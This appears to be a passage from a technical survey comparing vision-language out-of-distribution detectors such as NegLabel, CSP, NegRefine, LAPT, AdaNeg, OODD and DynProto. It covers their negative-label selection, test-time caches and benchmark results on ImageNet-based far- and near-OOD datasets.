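To check that the phrases raise p₂, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the softmax total an average label received from OOD images. Averaged over the four datasets, a CSP phrase received 2.6 times as much as a label from the original pool. The ratio was eleven on Textures but less than a quarter on iNaturalist, since plants vary little in the properties that the adjectives describe. To check independence, they compared the labels' text embeddings and found few near-synonyms between the two pools. This evidence is indirect, because two phrases with different embeddings can still match the same photographs.

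### How much CSP recovers on far-OOD data

The table gives FPR95 in percent. The middle four rows come from Chen and colleagues' ablation, which uses the averaged templates throughout. The last row repeats Jiang and colleagues' result with the true names of the OOD classes.

| Negative labels | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel as published | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
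| Nouns only | 1.40 | 16.63 | 33.90 | 57.62 | 27.39 |
| Nouns and plain adjectives | 1.51 | 16.52 | 32.00 | 47.39 | 24.36 |
| CSP phrases only | 13.94 | 17.58 | 32.43 | 18.74 | 20.67 |
| Nouns and CSP phrases | 1.54 | 13.82 | 29.69 | 25.78 | 17.71 |
| True OOD names | 1.47 | 7.11 | 25.32 | 24.88 | 14.69 |

The full method scores 17.71% with one random assignment of nouns to adjectives and averages 17.51% over ten assignments. The templates account for about one percentage point of the improvement over NegLabel, and the phrases account for most of the rest. CSP closes about three quarters of the gap between NegLabel and the true names. It closes nearly all of the gap on Textures but only about half on SUN.

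The result on Textures depends heavily on which of the 14 nouns are used. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with random subsets of 4, 7 or 10 nouns, five times for each size. FPR95 on Textures was between 20% and 24% in six of the 15 runs and between 40% and 46% in the other nine. The lower rates became more common as the subsets grew, as expected if a single noun, most likely "pattern", were responsible. Chen and colleagues reply that users can usually estimate the broad kinds of outlier they will face and choose the nouns accordingly. That is reasonable for a deployed system, but on the benchmark it uses knowledge of the outliers that the method is not supposed to have.

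The benchmark is unreliable for measuring small differences between detectors. *NegRefine* cites a manual check by the makers of NINCO, who found that 59.5% of sampled Places images and 25.6% of Textures images could be assigned to an ImageNet-1k class. Its own check put the share for SUN at 26.2%. A detector that accepted 95% of such images and rejected all the others would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places, far above CSP's 29%. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from rejecting photographs that show objects from ImageNet-1k classes. Chen and colleagues found that CSP accepted one such photograph, of a man on a ski slope, because it matched the ID class "ski". CSP's 1.4-point lead over AdaNeg is therefore weak evidence that it is the better detector, and AdaNeg has the higher AUROC (96.66% against 95.76%).

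### Why broad labels can hurt near-OOD detection

On the OpenOOD benchmark, CSP does worse than NegLabel on near-OOD images and slightly better on far-OOD images. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, report a near-OOD FPR95 of 73.14% for CSP and 69.45% for NegLabel.

A broad phrase can have a text embedding far from that of every ID class name and still describe many ID photographs. For example, CSP wrongly rejected an ID photograph of a doormat that matched "frosty view" and "cursive view". Such matches lower the scores of the lowest-scoring ID images, which set the threshold for FPR95.

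In an invented example, "beagle" is the only ID name and "meadow" the only negative label. A dim photograph of a beagle in snow has similarity 0.25 to "beagle" and 0.22 to "meadow", and scores 0.95. A foxhound indoors has similarities 0.24 and 0.22, and scores 0.88. If the beagle is the lowest-scoring ID image that the detector must keep, the threshold is 0.95 and the detector rejects the foxhound. Adding the negative label "snowy creature", with similarity 0.25 to the beagle photograph and 0.21 to the foxhound, lowers the scores to 0.49 and 0.84. The threshold must then drop to 0.49, and the detector accepts the foxhound as ID. A photograph of a field would score close to zero with either set of negative labels, so the lower threshold does no harm on far-OOD data.

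CSP does not do worse than NegLabel on every hard dataset. *NegRefine* reports almost identical FPR95 on NINCO for CSP and NegLabel (68.65% and 68.70%), so the decline on OpenOOD probably comes mainly from SSB-hard. On ImageNet-O, which consists of images that a conventional classifier misclassified with high confidence as ImageNet classes, CSP lowered FPR95 from 56.65% to 51.50%.

*NegRefine* reports the near-OOD test missing from Jiang and colleagues' experiments on list length. A longer list should help with near-OOD images if the most useful words for detecting them lie close to the ID names. As CSP's share of the pool rose from 15% to 100%, FPR95 fell from 68.65% to 65.28% on NINCO (near-OOD) but rose from 1.54% to 5.85% on iNaturalist (far-OOD). By this measure, near-OOD images favour a longer list and far-OOD images a shorter one, but the differences are only a few points. AUROC on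 NINCO worsened slightly, from 77.88% to 76.75%, so admitting closer words indiscriminately does little for near-OOD detection.

### NegRefine: removing harmful words

NegRefine starts from CSP's list and removes two kinds of words that match ID images. The first is subcategories of ID classes. For a photograph of a daisy, CLIP gave "african daisy" a similarity of 0.342 but gave the correct ID name, "daisy", only 0.319. The second is proper nouns. A beach photograph had a similarity of 0.315 to "costa rica" and 0.275 to "beach", perhaps because CLIP's training captions often mention Costa Rica with beaches.

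Before testing, a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, filters the negative labels. It checks whether each label is a proper noun and, if not, whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten closest ID names. WordNet's hierarchy was not reliable enough for the second check, since it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of below it. The two checks removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about a quarter of the list. Removing proper nouns should do little harm, because a general word such as "island" can still match a photograph of Tobago.

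Filtering cannot help when an ID photograph really does match a harmless negative label. One photograph of a bee on a flower had similarity 0.302 to "bee" and 0.319 to the negative label "tickseed sunflower". NegRefine tests whether the ID name adds anything to the description. It takes the five ID names and the five negative labels that best match the image, joins them into 25 phrases of the form "bee and tickseed sunflower", and compares each phrase with its negative label alone:

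$$S_{MM}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{s(x,\,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\,t_{ij})/\tau} + e^{s(x,\,n_j)/\tau}}$$

Here n_j is a negative label, t_ij is the phrase that joins it to ID name i, and s is the cosine similarity. The phrase about the bee had a similarity of 0.344, well above that of the ID name or the negative label alone. The final score is NegLabel's score plus 2 × S_MM. Its maximum is 3, and the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 2.85, so even an image with a perfect NegLabel score needs an S_MM of at least 0.925 to be accepted. For two ID examples, the phrase raised the similarity by 0.062 and 0.048, which gives S_MM values above 0.99. For an OOD image from NINCO, the phrase raised it by only 0.016, which gives an S_MM of 0.83.

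The joint phrases are sample-adaptive proxies because they differ from image to image, although their words come from a fixed list. They depend only on the current image, so NegRefine needs no test stream, no cache and no guess about which earlier images were OOD.

The next table shows FPR95 in percent. "Clean" is a set of 2,715 images from 12 common OOD datasets that people checked by hand to confirm they are OOD.

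| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 28.62 | 41.22 | 68.70 | 35.11 |
| CSP | 1.54 | 28.94 | 38.75 | 68.65 | 34.47 |
| CSP with filtering | 1.28 | 24.93 | 35.37 | 65.93 | 31.88 |
| CSP with the joint phrases | 1.74 | 26.23 | 35.26 | 63.57 | 31.70 |
| NegRefine (both) | 1.47 | 23.85 | 33.18 | 61.96 | 30.12 |

On these cleaner datasets, CSP's advantage over NegLabel nearly disappears. NegRefine improves on CSP for both far-OOD photographs (OpenImage-O) and near-OOD photographs (NINCO), where AUROC rises from 77.88% to 81.92%. This is evidence against the idea that a fixed vocabulary must get worse at detecting one kind of outlier to get better at detecting the other. However, the near-OOD evidence covers only NINCO and leaves out SSB-hard, where CSP seems to lose the most.

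With the joint phrases in place, removing the 307 subcategories lowered the average FPR95 by 0.88 points, more than the 0.61 points from removing all 1,749 proper nouns. Three other language models gave nearly the same results. The joint phrases are more sensitive to their settings. Using only the best ID name and negative label gave an average FPR95 of 36.86%, worse than CSP's, and averaging over the 25 phrases instead of taking the best one gave 38.89%. A larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, reduced NegRefine's FPR95 on NINCO to 47.40%, a bigger improvement than the refinements produced.

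The refinements do not help when there are only ten ID classes. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, NegRefine's FPR95 was 3.89% and CSP's was 3.30%. Ten classes are easy to separate from the rest, so few negative labels cause errors.

### LAPT: tuning the prompts in advance

NegLabel's results depended heavily on its text template. *LAPT* (Zhang et al., 2024) uses prompt tuning to learn the wording instead of choosing it by hand. Prompt tuning replaces template words such as "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, while CLIP's encoders stay fixed. LAPT learns separate vectors for ID classes and negative labels.

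LAPT needs only the ID class names from the user. It finds the negative labels itself and collects training images for both sets of labels by generating some and retrieving others from existing collections. It also trains on mixtures of image and text features and of ID and negative examples. The prompts stay fixed after this single round of training, so LAPT does not adapt at test time. Although the user supplies no images, Miyai and colleagues class LAPT with the few-shot methods, which learn from a small number of ID images, because it still has to obtain ID images in some way.

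Tang and colleagues list the following results on the OpenOOD benchmark, in percent.

| Method | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 69.45 | 75.18 | 23.73 | 94.85 |
| CSP | 73.14 | 74.88 | 21.52 | 95.87 |
| LAPT | 58.94 | 82.63 | 24.86 | 94.26 |

Compared with NegLabel, LAPT's training lowers near-OOD FPR95 by more than ten points but slightly worsens far-OOD detection. LAPT's near-OOD AUROC is marginally higher than 82.16%, the best figure that Tang and colleagues list for detectors trained on ImageNet's labelled images. This pattern would make sense if the training images help CLIP learn the boundary of each ID class, which matters most for outliers just outside it. Better recognition of the ID classes is unlikely to be the main reason for the near-OOD gain, since classification accuracy on ID images rose only from 66.82%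 to 67.86%.

LAPT's advantage can't be attributed to words alone, because LAPT also needs a training run for every new set of ID classes and uses thousands of images that NegLabel, CSP and NegRefine do not. But none of those images come from the test stream, so LAPT still shows that near-OOD detection can improve a great deal without test-time adaptation.

### Debiased Negative Mining

Peng and colleagues address false negative labels by adjusting the score. They start from the premise that any large corpus mixes true negatives with words that resemble ID classes, and that distance in CLIP's text space separates the two imperfectly. They assume that a share π of the corpus is ID-like. To find the average contribution of true negatives, they subtract π times the average over ID-like words from the average over the whole corpus, then rescale the result.

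The method first picks 12,000 representative words from WordNet, namely those whose 100 nearest neighbours lie closest. This choice ignores the ID classes altogether. To stand in for ID-like words, it adds a little random noise to the embeddings of the ID names. The score for one group of words is then

$$S(x) = \frac{\frac{1-\pi}{\lambda}P}{\frac{1-\pi}{\lambda}P + \bar N - \pi \bar P'}$$

P is the sum of e^{s/τ} over the ID names, N̄ is the average of e^{s/τ} over the corpus words in the group, P̄′ is the same average over the noisy copies, and λ is a constant that weights the negatives. Peng and colleagues set π to 0.5 because they cannot estimate it without labelled data. The words and the noisy copies stay fixed during testing, so the method is static.

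It lowered the average FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark from NegLabel's 25.40% to 22.37%. The largest improvement was on Textures, where FPR95 fell from 43.56% to 38.67%. Peng and colleagues call the result state of the art, but their tables omit CSP, which has a lower FPR95 of 17.51%, and they report no near-OOD test.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the bias. The noise is so small that the copies nearly coincide with the ID names, which makes P̄′ almost proportional to P. Within one group, the corrected score therefore depends on the ratio of P to N̄, as NegLabel's does, and ranks images in almost the same order. Averaging over groups can change the ranking somewhat, but choosing words from dense regions may matter more than the subtraction. Peng and colleagues found stable results over a wide range of π, which fits this explanation.

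### Can better selection replace adaptation?

On far-OOD images, better fixed words catch much of what NegLabel misses, though adaptation still does better. On OpenOOD's far-OOD sets, which leave out the heavily contaminated Places, FPR95 is 17.31% for AdaNeg and 21.52% for CSP. On near-OOD images, the ranking depends on whether training is allowed. AdaNeg's FPR95 of 67.51% is only about two points better than NegLabel's, while LAPT, which uses training, reaches 58.94%, far better than either. The case for adapting to test images is therefore weakest on near-OOD data, where a fixed list of distant words looked most inadequate.

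A fixed method also has a practical advantage: its score for an image does not depend on earlier images, so early mistakes cannot affect later decisions, and the method works from the first image. Adaptive methods lack this advantage and have to make up for it with better detection.

Among the fixed methods in these comparisons, CSP is best on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets and LAPT is best on its near-OOD sets. NegRefine is the most promising candidate for doing well on both without training, but its published comparison omits AdaNeg and LAPT. According to *NegRefine*, those two methods could be built on top of its refined list, in which case selection and adaptation would complement each other.

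## AdaNeg: proxies built from the test images

AdaNeg, which Zhang and Zhang presented at NeurIPS 2024, keeps NegLabel's list of words and adds a second set of proxies made from the test images. It needs no training and no labels. With ImageNet-1k as ID, it closes almost a third of the gap between NegLabel's AUROC and 100% on far-OOD data, but only about 6% of the gap on near-OOD data. Two later methods that also build proxies from test images do much better on near-OOD data, so AdaNeg's small gain there is not the most this approach can achieve.

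### The mismatch argument and ISOR

Zhang and Zhang built AdaNeg because NegLabel's fixed words may not match the outliers in the test data. The names of the OOD classes are unknown before testing, but the test images contain information about those classes.

To measure the mismatch, they defined the ID-Similarity to OOD Ratio (ISOR). It reuses NegLabel's score, but its input is a proxy n instead of an image, and the true OOD class names take the place of the negative labels:

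$$\mathrm{ISOR}(n) = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{\cos(n,\,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{\cos(n,\,e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{\cos(n,\,o_j)/\tau}}$$

The e_i are the vectors of the ID names, and the o_j are those of the true OOD names. A value near 0 means the proxy lies much closer to the OOD names than to the ID names. With ImageNet-1k as ID and SUN scenes as OOD, the mean was 0.073 for NegLabel's words and 0.039 for AdaNeg's proxies.

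These figures support the direction of the argument better than they support the size of the effect. A mean of 0.073 puts 93% of the softmax total on the true OOD names. If a single ID name and a single OOD name decided the result, a proxy would score 0.073 by being 0.025 closer to the OOD name than to the ID name, and 0.039 by being 0.032 closer. Because only the difference counts, a word far from everything can also get a low score. A word with similarity 0.50 to "beach" and 0.47 to "beagle" would score 0.05, even if it matches hardly any beach photographs.

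The comparison covers one pair of datasets and each method's 1,000 most discriminative proxies, a tenth of NegLabel's list. SUN is far-OOD, so the experiment doesn't test images that resemble the ID classes. The proxies also differ in type. NegLabel's are text vectors, while AdaNeg's come mostly from images, and the two types typically have different similarities to a class name. Jiang and colleagues found that the true OOD names worked much better on SUN than NegLabel's words, which is stronger evidence that those words fit the outliers poorly.

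### How AdaNeg fills its cache

AdaNeg processes the test stream, the sequence of unlabelled test images, and stores the vectors of some of them in a cache. The cache starts empty and has ten slots for each of the 1,000 ID names and 10,000 negative labels. For each image, AdaNeg does the following:

1. It computes the image's NegLabel score.
2. If the score is below 0.25, it treats the image as OOD and files the vector under the negative label that matches best.
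3. If the score is 0.75 or higher, it treats the image as ID and files the vector under the best-matching ID name.
4. If the score lies between the two cutoffs, it stores nothing.

When a label's ten slots are full, AdaNeg compares entropies, which measure how undecided NegLabel was about each image:

$$H = -S\log S - (1-S)\log(1-S)$$

S is NegLabel's score. The entropy H is largest at a score of 0.5 and falls towards zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. It is 0.56 at a score of 0.25 and 0.06 at 0.01. The new image replaces the stored image with the highest entropy if its own entropy is lower, so each label keeps the images about which NegLabel was most certain.

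With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution dataset, the cache takes 214.75 MB, which matches 110,000 slots of 512 numbers each. Zhang and Zhang call this a minor limitation that could matter on devices with little storage. AdaNeg processed 476 images per second, about 20% fewer than NegLabel.

### From stored images to proxies

AdaNeg builds a task-adaptive proxy for a label by averaging the vectors in the label's ten slots together with its text vector, then rescaling the result to length 1. Empty slots contain zeros and do not affect the direction. The proxy is therefore the text vector before any image arrives, and it shifts towards the images as the slots fill.

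A sample-adaptive proxy uses the same vectors but weights each one by its similarity to the current test image v:

$$c_i(v) \propto \sum_{l} e^{-5.5\,(1-\cos(v,\,m_{il}))}\; m_{il}$$

The m_il are the stored vectors of label i, including its text vector. Suppose a label has two stored images, with similarities 0.9 and 0.5 to the test image, and a text vector with similarity 0.25. Their weights are 0.577, 0.064 and 0.016. The task-adaptive proxy weights the three vectors equally, whereas here the closest image gets 88% of the total weight and the text vector 2.5%.

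AdaNeg then puts both kinds of proxy into the softmax formula that NegLabel uses for its text vectors. Images and texts occupy separate regions of CLIP's shared space (the modality gap), and an image usually has a higher cosine similarity with another image than with any text. If a test image has similarity 0.55 to a proxy made mostly from images and 0.30 to a text-only proxy, the first proxy's softmax share is e²⁵ times as large as the second's. Labels without stored images then contribute almost nothing to the score, which in effect compares the test image with stored ID and OOD images.

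Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, consider such image-to-image comparisons a weakness because CLIP was trained only to match images with texts. These comparisons may be less reliable than comparisons with text, but the results below leave little doubt that they are useful.

AdaNeg's final score adds the two parts:

$$S(v) = S_{\text{NegLabel}}(v) + 0.1\, S_{\text{sample}}(v)$$

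Since the second term is at most 0.1, it can reorder two images only if their NegLabel scores differ by less than 0.1. Differences this small are common among images that resemble ID classes. In the earlier example with "beagle" as the only ID name and "meadow" as the only negative label, a foxhound scored 0.9997 and a beagle 0.99995. If their image-based scores were 0.40 and 0.90, the totals would be 1.04 and 1.09, which are much easier to separate. The results hardly changed for weights between 0.01 and 1.

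### How much each step adds

Zhang and Zhang tested the scores separately on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Static text proxies (NegLabel) | 75.18 | 94.85 |
| Task-adaptive proxies | 75.76 | 96.20 |
| Sample-adaptive proxies | 76.03 | 96.35 |
| Static and task-adaptive | 76.49 | 96.45 |
| Static and sample-adaptive | 76.70 | 96.63 |

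Most of the far-OOD gain comes from replacing static proxies with task-adaptive ones built from stored images, which adds 1.35 points. Weighting the stored images separately for each test image adds only 0.15. On near-OOD data, these two steps add 0.58 and 0.27 points, and combining text and images adds another 0.67, more than either step. The far-OOD figure for the full method is uncertain because Zhang and Zhang's main results table lists 96.43% and the ablation lists 96.63%. With the lower figure, the sample-adaptive version would have no advantage over the task-adaptive one on far-OOD data once the text score is included.

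The small effect of per-image weighting is not surprising. The images under one label all matched the same word best, so they already resemble each other, and it makes little difference which of them gets the most weight. The softmax already adapts the comparison to each image by giving more weight to the labels closest to it.

AdaNeg also needs few stored images. In a test with 500 ID images and 400 images from SUN, which could fill less than 1% of the slots, its FPR95 was 10.12%, compared with 20.44% for NegLabel. With a hundred times as many images, AdaNeg's FPR95 was 9.50%.

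### Where the gain is large and where it disappears

AdaNeg's far-OOD improvement varies across the four datasets in the benchmark. On SUN, it lowers FPR95 from 20.53% to 9.50%, which closes about four fifths of the gap between NegLabel and the true OOD names. On Textures, FPR95 falls from 43.56% to 31.27%, which closes two thirds of the gap. On Places, it falls only from 35.59% to 34.34%, about an eighth.

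*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AdaNeg has a higher FPR95 than NegLabel on Places with three other CLIP models: 43.19% against 42.60% with ResNet-50, 38.45% against 34.94% with ViT-B/32, and 34.07% against 32.22% with ViT-L/14. AUROC on Places improved with all three, so AdaNeg ranked most images better but ranked some of the lowest-scoring ID images, which set the threshold, even lower. One cause could be that many Places photographs contain ImageNet objects. AdaNeg may store some of these photographs as OOD examples and then penalise ID images that look like them.

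AdaNeg also stores probable ID images, so it can adapt to unusual ID images. With sketches of the ImageNet classes in place of photographs, Hu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 12.76% for AdaNeg and 27.42% for NegLabel.

On near-OOD data, AdaNeg reaches an FPR95 of 60.10% on NINCO and 74.91% on SSB-hard. For NegLabel, Zhang and Zhang give only the average over the two sets, 69.45%. On NINCO, *NegRefine* reports 68.70% for NegLabel and *DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.99%, so AdaNeg is clearly better. The comparison on SSB-hard is less certain. Wu and colleagues measured 85.68% for NegLabel, which would make AdaNeg about 11 points better, but Zhang and Zhang's average implies roughly 70%, which would make AdaNeg about five points worse.

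The gain is much larger when CIFAR-100 is the ID set. Near-OOD AUROC rises from 70.58% to 84.62%, and FPR95 falls from 71.44% to 59.07%. One plausible reason is that CIFAR's images are tiny and blurred, so text vectors may fit them poorly, while stored images from the same source share the test image's flaws. With CIFAR-10 as ID, AdaNeg raised NegLabel's near-OOD AUROC only from 94.58% to 94.78%, although it reduced FPR95 from 28.75% to 20.40%.

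The oddest result came from a medical test in which the ID images were chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people, and the OOD images were X-rays of hands and CT scans. Both methods easily detected the hand X-rays. On the CT scans, AdaNeg raised AUROC from 63.53% to 93.48%, but FPR95 stayed at 100%.

Both figures can be true only if at least 5% of the chest X-rays score below every CT scan. Those X-rays alone cap AUROC at 95%, so AdaNeg must rank nearly all the others correctly. A threshold accepting 90% of the chest X-rays would therefore let through at most about 30% of the CT scans. AdaNeg greatly improved the ranking, but at the usual threshold the detector still accepted every CT scan.

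AdaNeg also works with trained prompts. Adding it to LAPT lowered the average FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark from 24.29% to 16.32%, with the largest reductions on Textures (from 40.11% to 24.25%) and SUN (from 20.59% to 9.98%). Adding it to NegPrompt, another prompt-tuning method, lowered the average from 23.27% to 17.62%. Zhang and Zhang report results for AdaNeg with LAPT only on far-OOD sets, although LAPT's advantage over NegLabel is on near-OOD data.

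### The gap between the cutoffs

The cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.75 come from a midpoint of 0.5 and a gap setting g, also 0.5. At g = 0, AdaNeg would try to store every image and split them at 0.5. Zhang and Zhang found that a larger gap improves far-OOD detection and a smaller one improves near-OOD detection.

Far-OOD images often have scores near zero, so a wide gap still admits plenty of them while keeping doubtful images out. Near-OOD images seldom score that low, so a wide gap leaves few of them in the cache. The effect is modest, with near-OOD AUROC varying by less than 1.5 points over the range tested and far-OOD AUROC by at most half a point.

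Zhang and Zhang use a gap of 0.5 throughout and suggest a smaller one when the user expects difficult outliers. But a user who knows which kind of outlier to expect could also choose better negative words in advance, and adaptation is meant for users who don't know this.

### The circularity of self-selected proxies

AdaNeg builds its proxies only from images that NegLabel has already scored. The foxhound in the earlier example scores 0.9997, so AdaNeg stores it as an example of a beagle. The next foxhound probably resembles the stored one more than it resembles most beagles, so its image-based score goes up, which reinforces the mistake. The replacement rule does not help, because the foxhound has a lower entropy than a real but unusual beagle with a score of 0.95 and can replace it.

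Conversely, an unusual photograph of an ID class can score below 0.25 and enter the cache as an OOD example, where it lowers the scores of similar ID images. *TINS* (2026), which describes a later test-time method, calls this "hard ID contamination".

NegLabel misclassifies near-OOD images as ID more often than other OOD images, so AdaNeg's cache is probably least accurate where improvement is most needed. This would fit the small near-OOD gain on ImageNet-1k. Zhang and Zhang do not report how many near-OOD images are cached as ID, so the size of the effect is unknown.

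Errors could do more damage if they influenced which images the cache admits next. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analyses this feedback. Let ρ be the share of wrong entries in a cache. The chance that the next entry is wrong is then approximately

$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho$$

where a is the error rate with a clean cache and b measures how strongly existing errors cause new ones. If b is below 1, the share of wrong entries settles at a/(1−b), or at 100% if that is smaller. With a = 4%, the cache ends up 4% wrong if b = 0, 8% wrong if b = 0.5 and 80% wrong if b = 0.95.

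Balachandran measured b at about 0.95 in each of 96 combinations of encoder and dataset, for caches that select new entries by comparing them with existing ones. In streams where outliers were rare and arrived in clusters, more than 90% of the supposed OOD examples were ID images. Balachandran also proved that this runaway process cannot occur if a fixed score and a strict threshold, both independent of the cache, determine what enters.

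AdaNeg partly meets that condition. It uses only NegLabel's fixed score, not the cache, to decide which images to store, so b is zero in this model and errors do not multiply. But AdaNeg has no calibrated threshold to keep the value of a low, and it cannot use the cache to correct NegLabel's mistakes. A foxhound that NegLabel misclassifies as a beagle goes into the ID part of the cache no matter how many foxhounds are already in the OOD part.

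### OODD: a queue of probable outliers

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler store without any labels. The method was designed for ordinary image classifiers, which have no text encoder. Before testing, it builds a fixed dictionary of ID vectors from the training images. It uses the crop of each image that the classifier recognises most confidently and keeps the better half for each class.

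During testing, OODD keeps a queue of the images least similar to that dictionary, up to 2,048 for ImageNet-1k. Once the queue is full, a new image enters only if it is less similar to the ID data than the most ID-like image in the queue, which it replaces. To avoid erratic scores at the start, OODD fills the queue beforehand with crops of training images that are hard for the classifier to recognise. The final score is the image's similarity to its 100th-closest ID vector minus its similarity to its fifth-closest vector in the queue. For example, an image with similarities of 0.70 and 0.85 scores −0.15.

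The table compares OODD with KNN, a nearest-neighbour score that uses ID training images but no stored outliers. Each cell gives KNN's result, then OODD's, in percent.

| ID set | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.22 → 56.98 | 80.18 → 82.10 | 53.65 → 24.74 | 82.40 → 93.64 |
| ImageNet-200 | 60.18 → 53.70 | 81.57 → 85.74 | 27.27 → 20.89 | 93.16 → 95.47 |
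| ImageNet-1k | 70.87 → 71.41 | 71.10 → 72.66 | 34.13 → 27.63 | 90.18 → 93.84 |

The far-OOD gains are large on CIFAR-100 and solid on both ImageNet sets. The near-OOD gains are smaller in most comparisons, and near-OOD FPR95 gets slightly worse on the full ImageNet-1k. The exception is ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, where near-OOD AUROC improves by more than four points.

In an ablation on ImageNet-200, nearly all of the improvement came from the queue. Adding the queue alone to the nearest-neighbour score lowered far-OOD FPR95 from 30.35% to 21.47%, compared with 20.89% for the complete method. A very large queue worked less well because it began to collect ID images.

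Yang and colleagues also added their outlier dictionary to CLIP-based detectors. With MCM, FPR95 averaged 24.79% on the four-dataset benchmark, slightly better than the 25.40% of NegLabel alone. With NegLabel, it averaged 18.79%, almost the same as AdaNeg's 18.92%. The 11,000 separate proxies may therefore contribute little to AdaNeg's far-OOD gain, since NegLabel does about as well with a plain store of earlier outliers. Places was again the exception, where adding the dictionary to MCM lowered AUROC from 89.77% to 87.10%.

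Balachandran lists OODD among the detectors that update a cache with their own pseudo-labels. But according to Yang and colleagues, OODD ranks images for its queue by their similarity to the fixed ID dictionary, so errors in the queue should not affect which images enter it.

### Online prototype learning: adjusting proxies instead of storing images

Hu and colleagues think that AdaNeg does not go far enough, because it still treats text vectors as valid anchors. They show that, given labelled images, the best proxy for a class is a weighted combination of image vectors. It therefore lies in the subspace that the image vectors span. If part of a text vector r lies outside that subspace, its squared distance from the best proxy is at least

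$$2\left(1 - \lVert P r\rVert\right)$$

where Pr is the part of r inside the subspace. If a fifth of the squared length lies outside, the bound is 0.21. Better wording may reduce the gap but cannot close it unless the text vector falls entirely inside the subspace.

On ImageNet, the bound could be zero even though the best proxies may differ greatly from the text vectors. CLIP-B/16's vectors have 512 dimensions, so a large and varied set of images could span the whole space, leaving no part of any text vector outside it. The case for replacing text vectors therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

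AdaNeg starts from NegLabel's 11,000 text vectors and adjusts them during testing. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 updates the ID proxies, and one with a score of at most 0.05 updates the OOD proxies. CLIP's softmax shares serve as approximate labels. The update moves a proxy towards the image if the proxy's current share is too low and away from it if the share is too high. The steps shrink as more images arrive, so the proxies settle. All test images share the same evolving proxies, which makes the method task-adaptive.

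On the OpenOOD benchmark, this raised near-OOD AUROC from AdaNeg's 76.70% to 85.80% and lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 67.51% to 52.86%. With CIFAR-100 as ID, near-OOD AUROC rose from AdaNeg's 84.62% to 89.36%.

Hu and colleagues select images with the same NegLabel score as AdaNeg but with stricter cutoffs, so neither circular selection nor the width of AdaNeg's gap can be the main reason for its small near-OOD gain. How a method uses the images appears to matter more. This may be because AdaNeg only averages images into a label's proxy, while the online updates also push proxies away from images they match too strongly, which should help most when classes lie close together. The result also fits AdaNeg's ablation, which shows that shared proxies can work very well without per-image weighting.

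### DynProto: grouping outliers by the class they resemble

Wu and colleagues organise the cache by ID class instead of by negative label. They observed that OOD images that a classifier assigns to the same ID class tend to look alike. The images wrongly assigned to "beagle", for instance, might mostly be foxhounds and harriers. Some will have low scores, which makes them easy to recognise as OOD, and these can help identify the harder ones.

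DynProto gives each ID class a cache of up to 30 images. It adds each low-scoring image to the cache of its predicted class and discards the oldest entry when the cache is full. It then clusters each cache and averages each cluster into one OOD proxy. Each ID proxy is the average of one class's training images. The score has the same form as NegLabel's, except that it multiplies the OOD total by five.

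For the first five batches of 512 images, DynProto uses MCM's score to decide which images to store. After that, it uses its own score and resets the cutoff for each batch to the point that splits the scores into the two tightest groups.

The next table shows results, in percent, for CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. The near-OOD columns average SSB-hard and NINCO, and the last column averages the four-dataset benchmark.

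| Method | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Four-dataset FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 69.45 | 75.18 | 25.40 |
| AdaNeg | 67.51 | 76.70 | 18.92 |
| LAPT | 58.94 | 82.63 | 23.40 |
| Online prototype learning | 52.86 | 85.80 | 12.79 |
| DynProto | 44.28 | 85.53 | 9.52 |

The two newer methods improve on LAPT's near-OOD results, which AdaNeg did not come close to matching. On the four-dataset benchmark, their FPR95 is also lower than the 14.69% average that NegLabel's score gets with the true OOD names. DynProto's largest gain is on SSB-hard, where its FPR95 is 37.51% and AdaNeg's is 74.91%. In the medical test, DynProto lowered the average FPR95 from NegLabel's 50.28% to 17.66%, so it rejected most of the CT scans that AdaNeg accepted.

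The comparison favours DynProto because DynProto uses ImageNet's labelled training images for its ID proxies, while AdaNeg and online prototype learning use none. Wu and colleagues' ablation does not separate this advantage from the effect of the cache. With MCM alone, near-OOD FPR95 was 84.70%. Adding the caches lowered it to 48.12%, and clustering lowered it to 44.28%. But adding the caches also replaces MCM's text proxies with averages of training images, so some of the 37-point improvement may come from better ID proxies.

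DynProto also shows that a poor starting detector need not ruin the cache. MCM is weak on near-OOD images, but the caches it begins to fill lead to a much better detector. In support of their explanation, Wu and colleagues found that in most classes the easily detected outliers resemble the hard ones more than the real members of the class. Selection errors still hurt detection. Filling the caches with 800 real OOD images before testing lowered the average FPR95 over all six datasets from 21.10% to 16.88%. DynProto relies on its own score after the fifth batch, so it is also more exposed than AdaNeg to the feedback that Balachandran describes. It did worse than NegLabel when outliers were extremely rare.

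The benchmarks probably help all of these methods because they include many images per class, 50 in SSB-hard and 200 in SUN. Once a method has stored a few images from a class, they can help it detect later ones. A deployed system that encounters an unfamiliar object only once would have to rely on the ID proxies and any unrelated outliers in the cache.

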